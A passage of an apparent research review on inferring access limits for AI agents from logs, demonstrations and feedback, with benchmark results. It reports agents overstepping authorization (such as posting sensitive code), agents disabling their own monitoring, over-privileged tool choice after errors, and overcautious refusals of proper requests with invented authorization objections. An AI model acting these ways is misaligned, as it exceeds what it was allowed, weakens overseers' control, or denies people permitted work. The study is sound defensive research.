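| Not counted | 25.8% | 46.1% |
| Not counted, but available to the program | 37.3% | 59.5% |

The highest benefit that any version reached fell from 86.8% to 59.6%, and even that required making every prediction with any statistical support. Much of the loss at the typical setting disappeared once the program could use the permissions that the researchers had deduced (last row). An agent should therefore read the log together with the existing permissions. With the log alone, it would waste questions on access that people already have, and in the second row more than half of the remaining questions would be about access that the owners didn't want to give.

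### Why permitted requests invite broad rules

People seldom ask for things they know they can't have, so an access log may consist almost entirely of permitted requests, and the rule "everyone may do everything" would be consistent with every entry. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, adds that the few refused requests mostly come from human error, so they are a poor sample of what a malicious user would try. Testing the rules on held-out data, the usual check in machine learning, doesn't reveal that they are too permissive, because the held-out data contains the same kinds of request as the rest.

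Forbidding everything that isn't in the log would be no better, since people like Eli would lose access that they need only occasionally. Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, look for a compromise. Their miner for permission tables had rejected any rule that granted something the table didn't. For logs, they treat the recorded access as a minimum and allow a rule to go beyond it at a price. A rule's quality is

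(n / length) × (1 − w × extra / total),

where n is the number of logged permissions that the rule covers and no earlier rule does, total is the number of permissions it grants, and extra is the number of those that don't appear in the log. The weight w sets the price.

In a hypothetical office of 20 staff, ten are clerks, and the log records eight of the clerks entering invoices. A rule's length here is the number of values it mentions, such as a job title, a name or an action.

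| Who may enter invoices | Length | Extra / total | Quality at w = 0 | Quality at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2 | 12/20 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Clerks | 3 | 2/10 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| The eight people in the log | 10 | 0/8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The rule that lets everyone enter invoices scores best without a penalty because it is short. Adding the penalty makes the rule about clerks score best instead, so the two clerks who haven't entered any invoices yet keep their access.

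The right penalty for granting permissions that are missing from the log depends on how complete the log is. In a nearly complete log, a missing permission is stronger evidence that the true policy denies it. Xu and Stoller would use a weight of 1.5 for a log with 60% of the permissions that the true policy grants. Nobody knows this percentage for a real log, but in three of their test cases an error of ten percentage points made little difference.

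The researchers had no real logs, so they generated some from policies they knew. When the logs were 60% complete, the overlap between the mined policies and the true ones averaged 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Less than 3% of the access that the mined policies granted went beyond what the true policies allowed. The researchers considered logs less than 90% complete a severe stress test.

Real logs can be much sparser. Cotrini Jimenez used one from Amazon with more than 12,000 users and 7,000 permissions, in which fewer than 7% of users had requested any given permission. That figure isn't directly comparable with Xu and Stoller's 60%, since most employees don't need most permissions. But when Cotrini Jimenez hid some of the granted requests in such sparse logs, the rules produced by Xu and Stoller's method allowed almost none of the hidden requests.

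### Rhapsody's test for broad rules

Rhapsody, the algorithm Cotrini Jimenez developed for sparse logs, also uses a measure called confidence, but defines it differently from the door-lock study. A rule's confidence is the number of granted requests it covers in the log, divided by the number of all possible requests it covers. Requests that nobody has made therefore lower its confidence.

This alone doesn't prevent overly broad rules. In an example from the thesis, a company has offices in France and the United States, and some of its staff have asked for a certain permission. The log shows that 75% of the French staff have received it, compared with 67% of the engineers, so "French staff may have it" looks like the better rule. The subgroups show otherwise:

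| Rule | Confidence | Confidence in each subgroup | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| French staff | 0.75 | Engineers 1, managers 1, secretaries 1, technicians 0 | 0 |
| Engineers | 0.67 | French 1, American 0.50 | 0.50 |

No French technician has ever asked for the permission, and the first rule would give it to all of them. Rhapsody's reliability measure catches this by scoring a rule on its weakest part:

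Rel_T(r) = min Conf(r ∧ r′),

where r is the rule, r′ is any further condition, and the minimum covers every combination that applies to at least T possible requests. The rule on its own counts as one of these combinations. T stops a subgroup of one or two people from sinking a good rule.

Rhapsody outputs every rule that covers at least T possible requests, has a reliability of at least K, covers no refused request and has no shorter equivalent. In the experiments, the best K was close to the share of all possible requests that the log showed as granted. If that share is 5%, a rule would meet this threshold if at least one in 20 possible requests in every sizeable subgroup had been granted. In a sparse log, this threshold is low and mainly removes rules that cover groups about which the log contains almost nothing.

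The reliability test still made a large difference. In most cases, Rhapsody's rules allowed more than 80% of the hidden requests that had been granted and almost none of those that had been refused. Similar methods without the test allowed more than 10% of the refused requests. When Cotrini Jimenez tuned those methods to be stricter, they allowed less than 40% of the granted ones.

Rhapsody also leaves out some access that the organisation wants. In the same example, the company's actual security policy gives American secretaries the permission, but none of them has requested it, so Rhapsody finds no rule for them. Cotrini Jimenez thinks this is the right result, because wrongful refusals are easier to notice than wrongful permissions. The thesis proposes an evaluation that penalises a method for allowing requests with no support in the log, even those the security policy would allow.

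That is sensible for security, but it means a high score doesn't measure how well a method recovers what the organisation intended. If an American secretary asked an agent for help with a task that required this permission, the agent shouldn't treat the absence of a rule as a decision against her, because nobody in her position has asked before. The agent should ask whoever is responsible.

Researchers who build these miners generally expect a person to check the output. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) describes administrators comparing the mined policy with the current one and deciding whether the permissions nobody uses are necessary. The paper also calls for mined policies to be simple because people have to review them.

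The managers who know what the organisation wants may be unable to read even simple formal rules. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) therefore uses a language model to rewrite mined rules as a plain report that managers can correct. The paper treats the log as the policy in practice, which may have drifted far from what managers intend. If Dee read in such a report that auditors approve payments, she might realise at once that Fay can still approve them.

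### Learning limits from an agent's test runs

Agents leave records too, often including the instruction, each tool they used and its input. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) turns such records into access rules. People first use the agent for ordinary work during a trial period, called staging, while the system records what the agent does. From these runs, the system builds a graph of permitted sequences, in which one tool may follow another only if it did so during staging. It also groups similar inputs to each tool and derives limits from them, such as a range of times or a pattern for file names. A language model merges the patterns into a shorter list. After staging, the system checks each tool use against both the graph and the limits.

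The researchers tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, they used 60 harmless requests to learn the rules, then tested the rules on 40 other harmless requests and ten that should trigger a violation. The system caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly rejected eight of the 80 harmless requests. With only 20 violations, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The system also flagged another six harmless runs in which the agent invented a file name or chose an irrelevant tool.

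These rules describe what the agent did in staging. In one example, the research assistant may read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in the records. Probably nobody wanted a limit at 07:33. The same rule's file pattern, as printed, ends with an alternative that matches any text file whose path contains no spaces, although Abaev and colleagues describe the pattern as restricting the agent to two folders. The number of runs also matters, since patterns learned from ten runs accepted any text.

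The method's only link to what people want is its assumption that nothing improper happens during staging. If the payments office's agent changed a supplier's bank details during a trial run and nobody objected, the change would become part of the permitted workflow. Abaev and colleagues suggest removing rare inputs or having IT staff review them. That might catch a single strange change, but it might also remove legitimate work that comes up once a quarter.

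### Learning from what the user asked for

A user's past instructions are better evidence of what they want than the agent's actions alone. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A second language model, the "digital twin", decides whether a coding agent may open a particular file or other resource. It doesn't judge commands, because an agent can hide a dangerous command in a script with a harmless name.

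The twin's records contain the user's current and past instructions and any permissions the user personally granted. Rathee and colleagues found that these weren't enough. A user who asks the agent to "summarize my tax documents" doesn't say where the documents are, and a user who has given the agent broad access never approves individual files. The records therefore also list which files the agent opened for each past task.

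An attacker can exploit file names, for example by adding a file called "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt" to a shared code project so that both the agent and the twin mistake it for the user's tax return. Pincer replaces each part of a file's path with a random code before passing it to the twin. The twin can still tell that two files are in the same folder, but not that one of them has "tax" in its name.

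It then votes three times, and the agent gets access only if all three votes are in favour:

- One vote uses the instructions, the user's past permissions and the coded record of past accesses.
- Another also takes into account the file's contents and the agent's reason for wanting it.
- The remaining vote adds a policy that the twin drafted at the start of the task, before the agent had read anything that might widen its scope.

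Untrusted text can influence the second vote, but it can't produce a grant on its own, because the first vote has to be favourable too. If the twin keeps refusing something the agent needs, it can ask the user.

Existing tests of agent security don't follow one user over time, so Rathee and colleagues created a synthetic dataset of users working with their agents over several days. Pincer did better on it than several alternatives, including other language-model judges. The twin drafts its policy from the real file names, and this extra information cut the success rate of attacks from 40% to 20%.

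Of these systems, Pincer comes closest to learning what a particular person wants, because it draws on that person's own instructions and approvals. The record of past accesses is weaker evidence because it includes files that an automatic reviewer or the twin itself approved, as well as files the user approved. If the twin wrongly lets the agent read a folder of salaries, that access becomes part of the history behind its later decisions. If the record showed who approved each access, the twin could give the user's own approvals more weight. The test also used invented users, so it doesn't show how well the twin would follow a real person whose habits change.

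### Learning from corrections

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts from mistakes. A language model first converts each action into a standard form, with fields such as the data involved, the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone authorised it. Formal rules then determine whether the action is allowed. One rule might block sending confidential data to anyone outside the organisation.

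After each batch of actions, the system receives labels giving the correct decisions. A language model proposes rule changes that would fix the errors, such as adding a rule or splitting one that is too broad. A checking program rejects any set of rules in which two could apply to the same action and give opposite answers. It also counts how many previously correct decisions each proposal would reverse, so that the system can weigh the errors fixed against the errors introduced. A new rule takes effect only once enough labelled cases support it, and it can stop applying if later cases contradict it.

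Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three sets of agent safety and security cases, ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. It had the highest F1 score on all three. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were real problems with the share of real problems that were flagged. The scores exclude actions that none of VEPA's active rules covered. VEPA kept its advantage when the researchers corrupted some of the feedback.

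VEPA learns what the people who supply the labels consider correct. If Dee labelled the payments agent's decisions, the rules would gradually come to reflect her judgement, much as owners' refusals shaped the rules about doors. The benchmark labels reflect general ideas of safe behaviour, so the results don't show how well VEPA would learn one office's preferences.

Its rules are also limited to the fields in the standard form. After a payment to a forged account, Dee might want the agent to change bank details only when a colleague has phoned the supplier. If no field can record the phone call, the closest available rule may be to refuse every such change, including those Dee would approve.

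## Whether limits learned from people suit AI agents

Even if Dee corrected the rules until they described exactly what Ben should and shouldn't do, they would still be rules for Ben, who works at a human pace, sits opposite Ana and wants to keep his job. An agent that took over his account would have the same permissions without these restraints. Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they learn a limit by watching one machine or person and then apply it to another.

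### Learning limits from what people avoid

Inverse constraint learning infers rules from actions that would have brought people more reward but that they didn't take. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) describes a robot that gets more reward the faster it reaches a goal. The shortest route crosses a lower bridge, but an expert always takes a longer route over an upper one. The reward doesn't explain the detour, so the robot can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, even if it never learns that there is a lion on it. This robot sees the expert's actions, whereas the robot in Alice's room saw only the results of hers.

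The method needs demonstrations and the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is known and that the demonstrator is roughly rational. Without constraints, such a person would take a path ξ with probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the path's total reward. Let Ξ_C be the set of paths that a constraint set C rules out, and D the set of demonstrated paths. The best constraint set is then

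C* = arg max P(Ξ_C), subject to D ∩ Ξ_C = ∅.

C* rules out as much as possible of what the person would probably have done without constraints, while allowing everything the person actually did. The algorithm starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time.

For example, suppose Ben has three ways to handle a supplier's new account number, and the reward is the time he saves.

| What Ben could do | Reward | Probability without constraints |
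|---|---|---|
| Enter the number from the invoice | 3 | 67% |
| Phone the supplier, then enter the number himself | 2 | 24% |
| Phone the supplier, then ask Dee to enter the number | 1 | 9% |

Ben always phones the supplier and then asks Dee to enter the account number. The rule "phone first" would raise the probability of this from 9% to 27%. The rule "clerks may not enter account numbers" would raise it to 100%, but so would "one person must phone and another must enter the number". The last two rules differ on whether Ben's agent may enter the number if Dee phones the supplier and asks it to. Ben's past behaviour fits both rules equally well, so it can't show which is right.

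There may also be no rule, and Ben just finds the form tedious, in which case the reward is wrong. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually assume they know the reward and choose the smallest set of constraints that best explains the behaviour. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, instead look at paths that earn more reward than the demonstrated ones, and treat a point on them as forbidden if it is farther from anything demonstrated than a distance the researcher chooses. If that distance is zero, nearly everything the demonstrators didn't do becomes forbidden, whereas the rules that algorithms mine from logs can err by allowing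 too much.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove the inference behind these methods, which is that if the demonstrator followed the best permitted plan, any plan that scores higher must break a constraint somewhere. Their system generates such plans with a learned model of how the robot moves, so nobody has to demonstrate anything unsafe. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for the best earlier method they tested.

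People don't reliably follow the best permitted plan. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that its method would learn constraints that make a poor demonstrator's behaviour look optimal. If Ben asks Dee only out of habit, an agent could mistake the habit for a rule. It could also miss a real rule. Scobee and Sastry's method learns only constraints that every demonstration satisfies, so if Ben once entered an account number himself in an emergency, the method would not learn that clerks may not do so.

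### Limits that depend on who was observed

Even perfect demonstrations would leave a problem, which *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with someone driving through a forest. The driver's only rule is not to hit a tree. But a car that is too close to a tree and moving too fast will hit it whatever the driver does, so a good driver never gets into that position either.

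Engineers call the states in which the car has already crashed the failure set. The backward reachable tube also includes every state from which a crash is unavoidable. The tube depends on the system's dynamics, meaning how the system moves and responds to its controls. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², and 50 metres if it can brake at only 4 m/s². If neither car has room to swerve, the tube in front of the tree is twice as long for the car with weaker brakes, although the tree is in the same place.

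Qadri and colleagues prove that demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set from the tube, because avoiding either one means avoiding the other. The tube contains the failure set, and entering the tube leads to failure.

They also prove which of the two the method learns. It compares the expert with a learner that pursues the same reward without constraints, and gives each state s the score

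log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits that state. The proof assumes that both act with some randomness, so that the learner sometimes visits every state and the expert sometimes visits every safe one. The score is then infinite throughout the tube, which the expert never enters, and finite everywhere else. The method therefore learns to avoid the whole tube, and not just the tree. If the expert also avoids some safe states for other reasons, the learned constraint grows to include those too, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) points out.

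To test this, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving around a circular obstacle. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and the other by only 0.7. Both had to cope with disturbances, such as wind. The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They then applied a method from Kim, Swamy and colleagues' *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. The method looks for a constraint that holds across many tasks. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

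The learned constraints resembled the tubes that the researchers had calculated separately. The agile car's constraint nearly matched the obstacle, while the other car's was noticeably larger. The match with the tubes wasn't perfect, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. They suggest that earlier studies seemed to recover the true constraint because those studies commonly used agile robots, whose tubes are hardly bigger than the obstacles.

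The theory predicts what happens when another robot uses a learned constraint:

| Robot observed | Robot that uses the constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very agile | Less agile | Works well, because the constraint is almost the obstacle itself |
| Less agile | More agile | Too cautious, because the constraint includes a margin that the new robot doesn't need |
| Moderately agile | Least agile | Too cautious, because the new robot adds its own margin to the existing one |

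In all three cases the robot avoids the obstacle, provided that the constraint leaves it some way to complete its task.

### Limits that transferred

Other researchers have transferred learned constraints between robots. Anwar and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot not to cross a line, then applied the constraint to the same robot with two legs disabled and to a simple point-like robot with a different task. Both performed as well as experts that knew the constraint. For the point-like robot, the researchers had trained the constraint only on position, leaving out the legs and joints it lacked. Two simpler methods also kept the robots behind the line, but they blocked so much other behavior that the robots earned less reward than they would have with no constraint.

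In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023), a robot had to carry a bar on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. In simulation, the learned tilt limit also worked for objects of other shapes, with success rates of up to 89.1%. A real robot arm learned the limit with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object. The tray stayed the same, and the researchers had helped the method separate the goal from the tilt limit by choosing which features described the task. Peng and Billard changed even less, using the same arm and the same cups as obstacles, with new starting points and goals.

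These constraints applied to features that mattered in the same way before and after the transfer, such as the position of a line or the tilt of an object. The results are therefore compatible with those of Qadri and colleagues, who suggest expressing constraints in features that don't depend on a robot's dynamics.

If the robot stores a constraint as a penalty rather than a ban, it may also break the constraint when the rewards change. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a dangerous path earns 2 and a safe one earns 1. A penalty of 1.1 for danger would explain why an expert takes the safe path. But if the dangerous path earns 2.1 in a new setting and the safe one 0.9, the dangerous path still comes out ahead after the penalty, by 1.0 to 0.9. A ban would still rule it out. In tests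 on four small grids, learned penalties led to unsafe behaviour when the rewards and the randomness of movement increased, while learned bans kept the agents safe. Similarly, an agent that learned Ben's reluctance to enter account numbers as a penalty of 20 minutes might enter one itself whenever a payment was urgent enough.

### From robots to the payments office

These studies didn't observe office staff, so they apply to the payments office only by analogy. But Anwar and colleagues discuss how people handle incomplete instructions, noting that someone can safely ask a human driver to minimise travel time because people share "unwritten and unspoken constraints", such as not endangering passers-by.

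Suppose Ben has permission to open all 40,000 supplier records and reads about 60 a day. At that rate, he would need about 667 working days, or nearly three years, to read them all. An agent that read one per second would finish in just over 11 hours. The office may never have decided whether a clerk should read every record, because no clerk had the time.

Inverse constraint learning could infer two different policies from Ben's behaviour, neither of which anyone in the office chose. The result depends on whether the method compares him with an unconstrained person or an unconstrained agent. A person of Ben's speed would also read about 60 records a day, so the method would infer no limit, and the agent could copy the whole database. An unconstrained agent would read far more, so the method would infer a limit of about 60 a day, which might stop the agent from doing useful work such as finding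 duplicate suppliers.

Scobee and Sastry give a similar example of a car that is subject to a legal speed limit of 100 km/h and whose engine can't accelerate it faster than 4 m/s². Their method treats both limits as constraints. The driver of a more powerful car should obey the speed limit but needn't accelerate as slowly. Similarly, an agent needn't copy limits that come from Ben's lack of time, but his records of use don't show which limits come from lack of time and which come from a rule.

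Letting the agent copy the database is also worse than the errors Qadri and colleagues describe, because their robots always learn a constraint that contains the obstacle. Ben could never come close to reading the whole database, so his behaviour gives no evidence about whether the office would object.

Other things besides time restrain the clerk. During his training, a manager may have told him about a forged invoice that cost the office a month's profit. He could be dismissed for looking up colleagues' salaries, so he doesn't, and if he started printing the supplier list, Ana would ask why. The permission table doesn't record these restraints, but they may be why the office can safely give clerks broad access. An agent may know about invoice fraud in general, but it has no job to lose and no colleague sitting opposite it. The office could replace some of the missing restraints, for instance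 with an alert when any account opens more than 200 records in an hour.

Other limits make sense only for people. If the office caps batches at 50 invoices because tired clerks make typing errors, the cap may slow an agent down without any benefit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise warns that a fixed minimum distance learned from recorded behaviour could be too cautious in some conditions and dangerously lax in others.

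Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the constraints that all of them obey. The systems would keep different safety margins around the same obstacle. In the office, comparing Ben with a trainee and an experienced temp might filter out his personal habits. But all three are people who lack the time to read 40,000 records, so the comparison wouldn't show whether the office minds someone reading them all.

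### Reading a rule in the setting its author had in mind

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design*. They argue that a robot should treat its instructions as evidence of what the person who wrote them wants, and interpret them in the setting that person was thinking of. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any, so a robot that takes her instructions literally may drive into it.

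Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote for each feature, M̃ the setting she had in mind, and w a guess at the weights she really wants. The probability of that guess is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that her written weights produce in M̃, and β measures how good she is at writing instructions. Z(w) corrects for how well other instructions would have served the same wishes. Since M̃ contains no lava, changing the weight on lava changes neither φ̃ nor wᵀφ̃, so the instructions leave the robot as uncertain about lava as before. The robot then samples several plausible sets of weights and picks the path with the best worst-case result.

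The researchers designed rewards for maps of dirt and grass, then tested robots on maps with 5% lava. The cautious robots ran into lava less often than those that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had no label for lava, only sensor readings that differed from those for familiar ground. All the methods did worse when software first classified the ground as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for a target. A permission table can hide a similar difference by recording both a single lookup and a bulk download as "read".

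The permission to open supplier records is also evidence of what the office wants from clerks. A clerk who opens 60 records a day would behave much the same whether the office meant "read as many as you like" or "read only what today's work needs", so the permission doesn't favour either reading. Suppose the agent wants to look for duplicate suppliers and is 95% sure that the office wouldn't mind bulk reading. The values in this table are invented.

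| Plan | Value if bulk reading is fine | Value if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 40,000 records | 10 | −50 | 7 |
| Read only suppliers with overdue invoices | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first plan has the better average, but an agent that guards against the worst case would choose the second.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would make their robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The robot also needs a baseline to compare its options with. If the baseline is staying where it is, a very uncertain robot will tend not to move. In their tests, the robots did best when the baseline was typical behaviour in the original setting. An uncertain agent in the payments office might similarly fall back on Ben's usual way of working, since doing nothing would leave suppliers unpaid.

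Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving the problem. If Ben got his permission before the office had any agents, whoever granted it was probably thinking of people, so the agent should ask Dee whether it may read every supplier record to find duplicates.

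## How agents behave with and without the organisation's rules

In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents stop at such limits. Some gave an agent a task and the means to go beyond it, without stating any rules. Others told the agent who was allowed to do what, or used software to restrict its permissions.

### Finding the limits from the task alone

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In one task based on these cases, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code in a forum reply.

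The benchmark AuthorizationBench describes each task with a contract (I, C, O), where I is the user's instruction, C lists what counts as completing it, and O lists actions that go beyond it. A run counts as overstepping if the agent does anything in O, even if no harm follows. The benchmark turns 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. The agent can take the improper actions in the simulated environment. It can also contact a simulated user, who refuses improper proposals but never volunteers where the limit is.

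Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, produced 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, with rates for individual set-ups ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. Runs that completed the task were about as likely to include an improper action (19.1%). More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. That rate is probably too high for everyday work, because every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped. But the count also leaves out any improper action that isn't in O, which makes the rate lower than it would otherwise be.

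In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than when somebody had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to a company disclosure in October 2026 reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

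Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of work, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when agents consulted the user. This is a correlation, and consulting may not have caused the difference, because the agents decided when to ask and may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easier to see. The simulated user also always gave the right answer, which a busy person might not do.

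### Working out the permissions a task needs

An agent could also start by listing the access it needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks. A model reads the instruction, inspects the environment and states which files the agent may read, change or run. The researchers compared the model's list with labels that people had reviewed, then ran the tasks and some attacks under the permissions it had chosen.

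Leading models often wrote permission lists that left out access the task required and included access that was unnecessary or sensitive. In the payments office, such a model might let an agent read staff salaries but not the purchase orders it needs to check the invoices. Making a model generally stricter or more lenient therefore wouldn't fix its errors. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently.

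Splitting the work into two steps reduced the success of attacks on every model tested, and raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict. The model first simulated the task from start to finish to list everything it might need, then reviewed each entry and removed what it couldn't justify.

*Visual Authority Drift* (2026) studies how the design of permission screens affects agents. It too counts a needless refusal as an error, even though refusing grants less access than the task requires. Both studies compare the agent's choice with a minimum set of permissions. Xu showed that a task can have several minimum sets, so some apparent errors may be acceptable alternatives.

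### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

ToolPrivBench tests whether an agent chooses a lower-privilege tool when it has permission to use every tool it sees. The benchmark, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), has 544 scenarios with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three have broader access, affect more people or bypass a safeguard. To check someone's calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only reads calendars or one that also reaches email and files.

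The three more modest tools sometimes failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a violation if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors had a large effect even on the better models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one after trying one modest tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. An agent in the payments office might likewise try the supplier form twice, get an error each time, and then edit the supplier database directly, which its permissions would also allow.

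Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce how often it chose needlessly powerful tools. For one small model, this training cut its harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of needlessly powerful choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

The test assumes that each tool has a fixed level of power. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) evaluates whole sequences of actions instead, because a terminal command's effect depends on its arguments and the state of the system. For example, the same delete command can remove one temporary file or a year of invoices.

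### Telling the agent who may do what

None of these agents received the organisation's access rules. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four related open-source programs for running agents and found that none gives the model information about the user's permissions. The benchmark measures how much difference this information makes.

SudoBench has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and tools, but they differ in one fact that makes the request proper in one and improper in the other. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the proper request and not the improper one, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

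In one example, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete any action items. One of the items is to send a client's contact list to a named member of staff. The system identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague in one version of the example, and as an outsider whose identity it couldn't verify in the other.

| What differs between the halves | The agent should act if | Pairs passed without this information | Pairs passed with it |
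|---|---|---|---|
| The user's permissions | They cover the action | 4.9% | 51.8% |
| The author of a document that asks for the action | The author is a verified colleague | 6.2% | 49.6% |
| The permissions that apply when a verified colleague's document asks | They cover the action | 6.2% | 50.2% |

Without the deciding fact, a model sees two identical requests and can pass only by happening to answer them differently. The researchers also gave ten models both kinds of information together, the author's identity and the list of permissions. These are the average outcomes over all the pairs:

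| Information given to the model | Right on both | Carried out both | Carried out neither | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Author | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Permissions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

The information mainly helped models refuse improper requests. They refused 40% of these without it and 86% with it. But they failed about 37% of proper requests with both kinds of information, only slightly fewer than the 39% they failed with none.

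Siu and colleagues also calculated that the pass rate would rise only to 63% if software blocked every improper action. Blocking doesn't help when a model refuses to take an action the task requires. For example, if an agent won't open an invoice because it contains bank details, the supplier still goes unpaid.

An audit of 500 of these failures found that in 22% the model objected that the material was sensitive, for example because "this is HR data". In another 12% it claimed that some authorisation was missing, although the system had not indicated this. These models gave too little weight to the firm's access policy, which is good evidence of what the firm wants. If the firm lets its head of strategy use personnel files, it has presumably already considered that they are sensitive.

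Some failures happened because the test stopped each run after five turns. Even excluding runs that hit this limit, models with both kinds of information failed a third of proper requests. Results also varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of improper requests but completed only 33% to 61% of proper ones, while Grok 4.20 completed 79% of proper requests but refused only 32% of improper ones. The tests ran in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

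In SudoBench, the user or a colleague always requests a specific action, and the permissions determine only whether the agent may carry it out, so the model never has to infer a purpose from a permission. The answer key also assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent work. In the payments office, that would let Fay, the auditor, set tasks for Ben's agent in a memo, which Dee might not agree to.

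### Showing how powerful each tool is

A system can also tell the agent how much power each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated ToolPrivBench with a label on every tool. Each label gave the type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary personnel tools have costs of 3 or 4, while the tool that writes directly to the employee database has a cost of 8.

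The first call to each ordinary tool failed, but a second call would have worked. The researchers compared the labels with an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level after an error. The table gives the share of scenarios that the five larger models completed without using a powerful tool.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
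| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. ToolPrivBench's own measure doesn't count these cases as violations, so the labels look more effective by that measure, halving the model's violations from 38.4% to 19.1%. The labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, whereas the instruction specified what to do after an error. Labels that gave each tool's response time didn't reduce violations on any model, so the effect came from the information about power.

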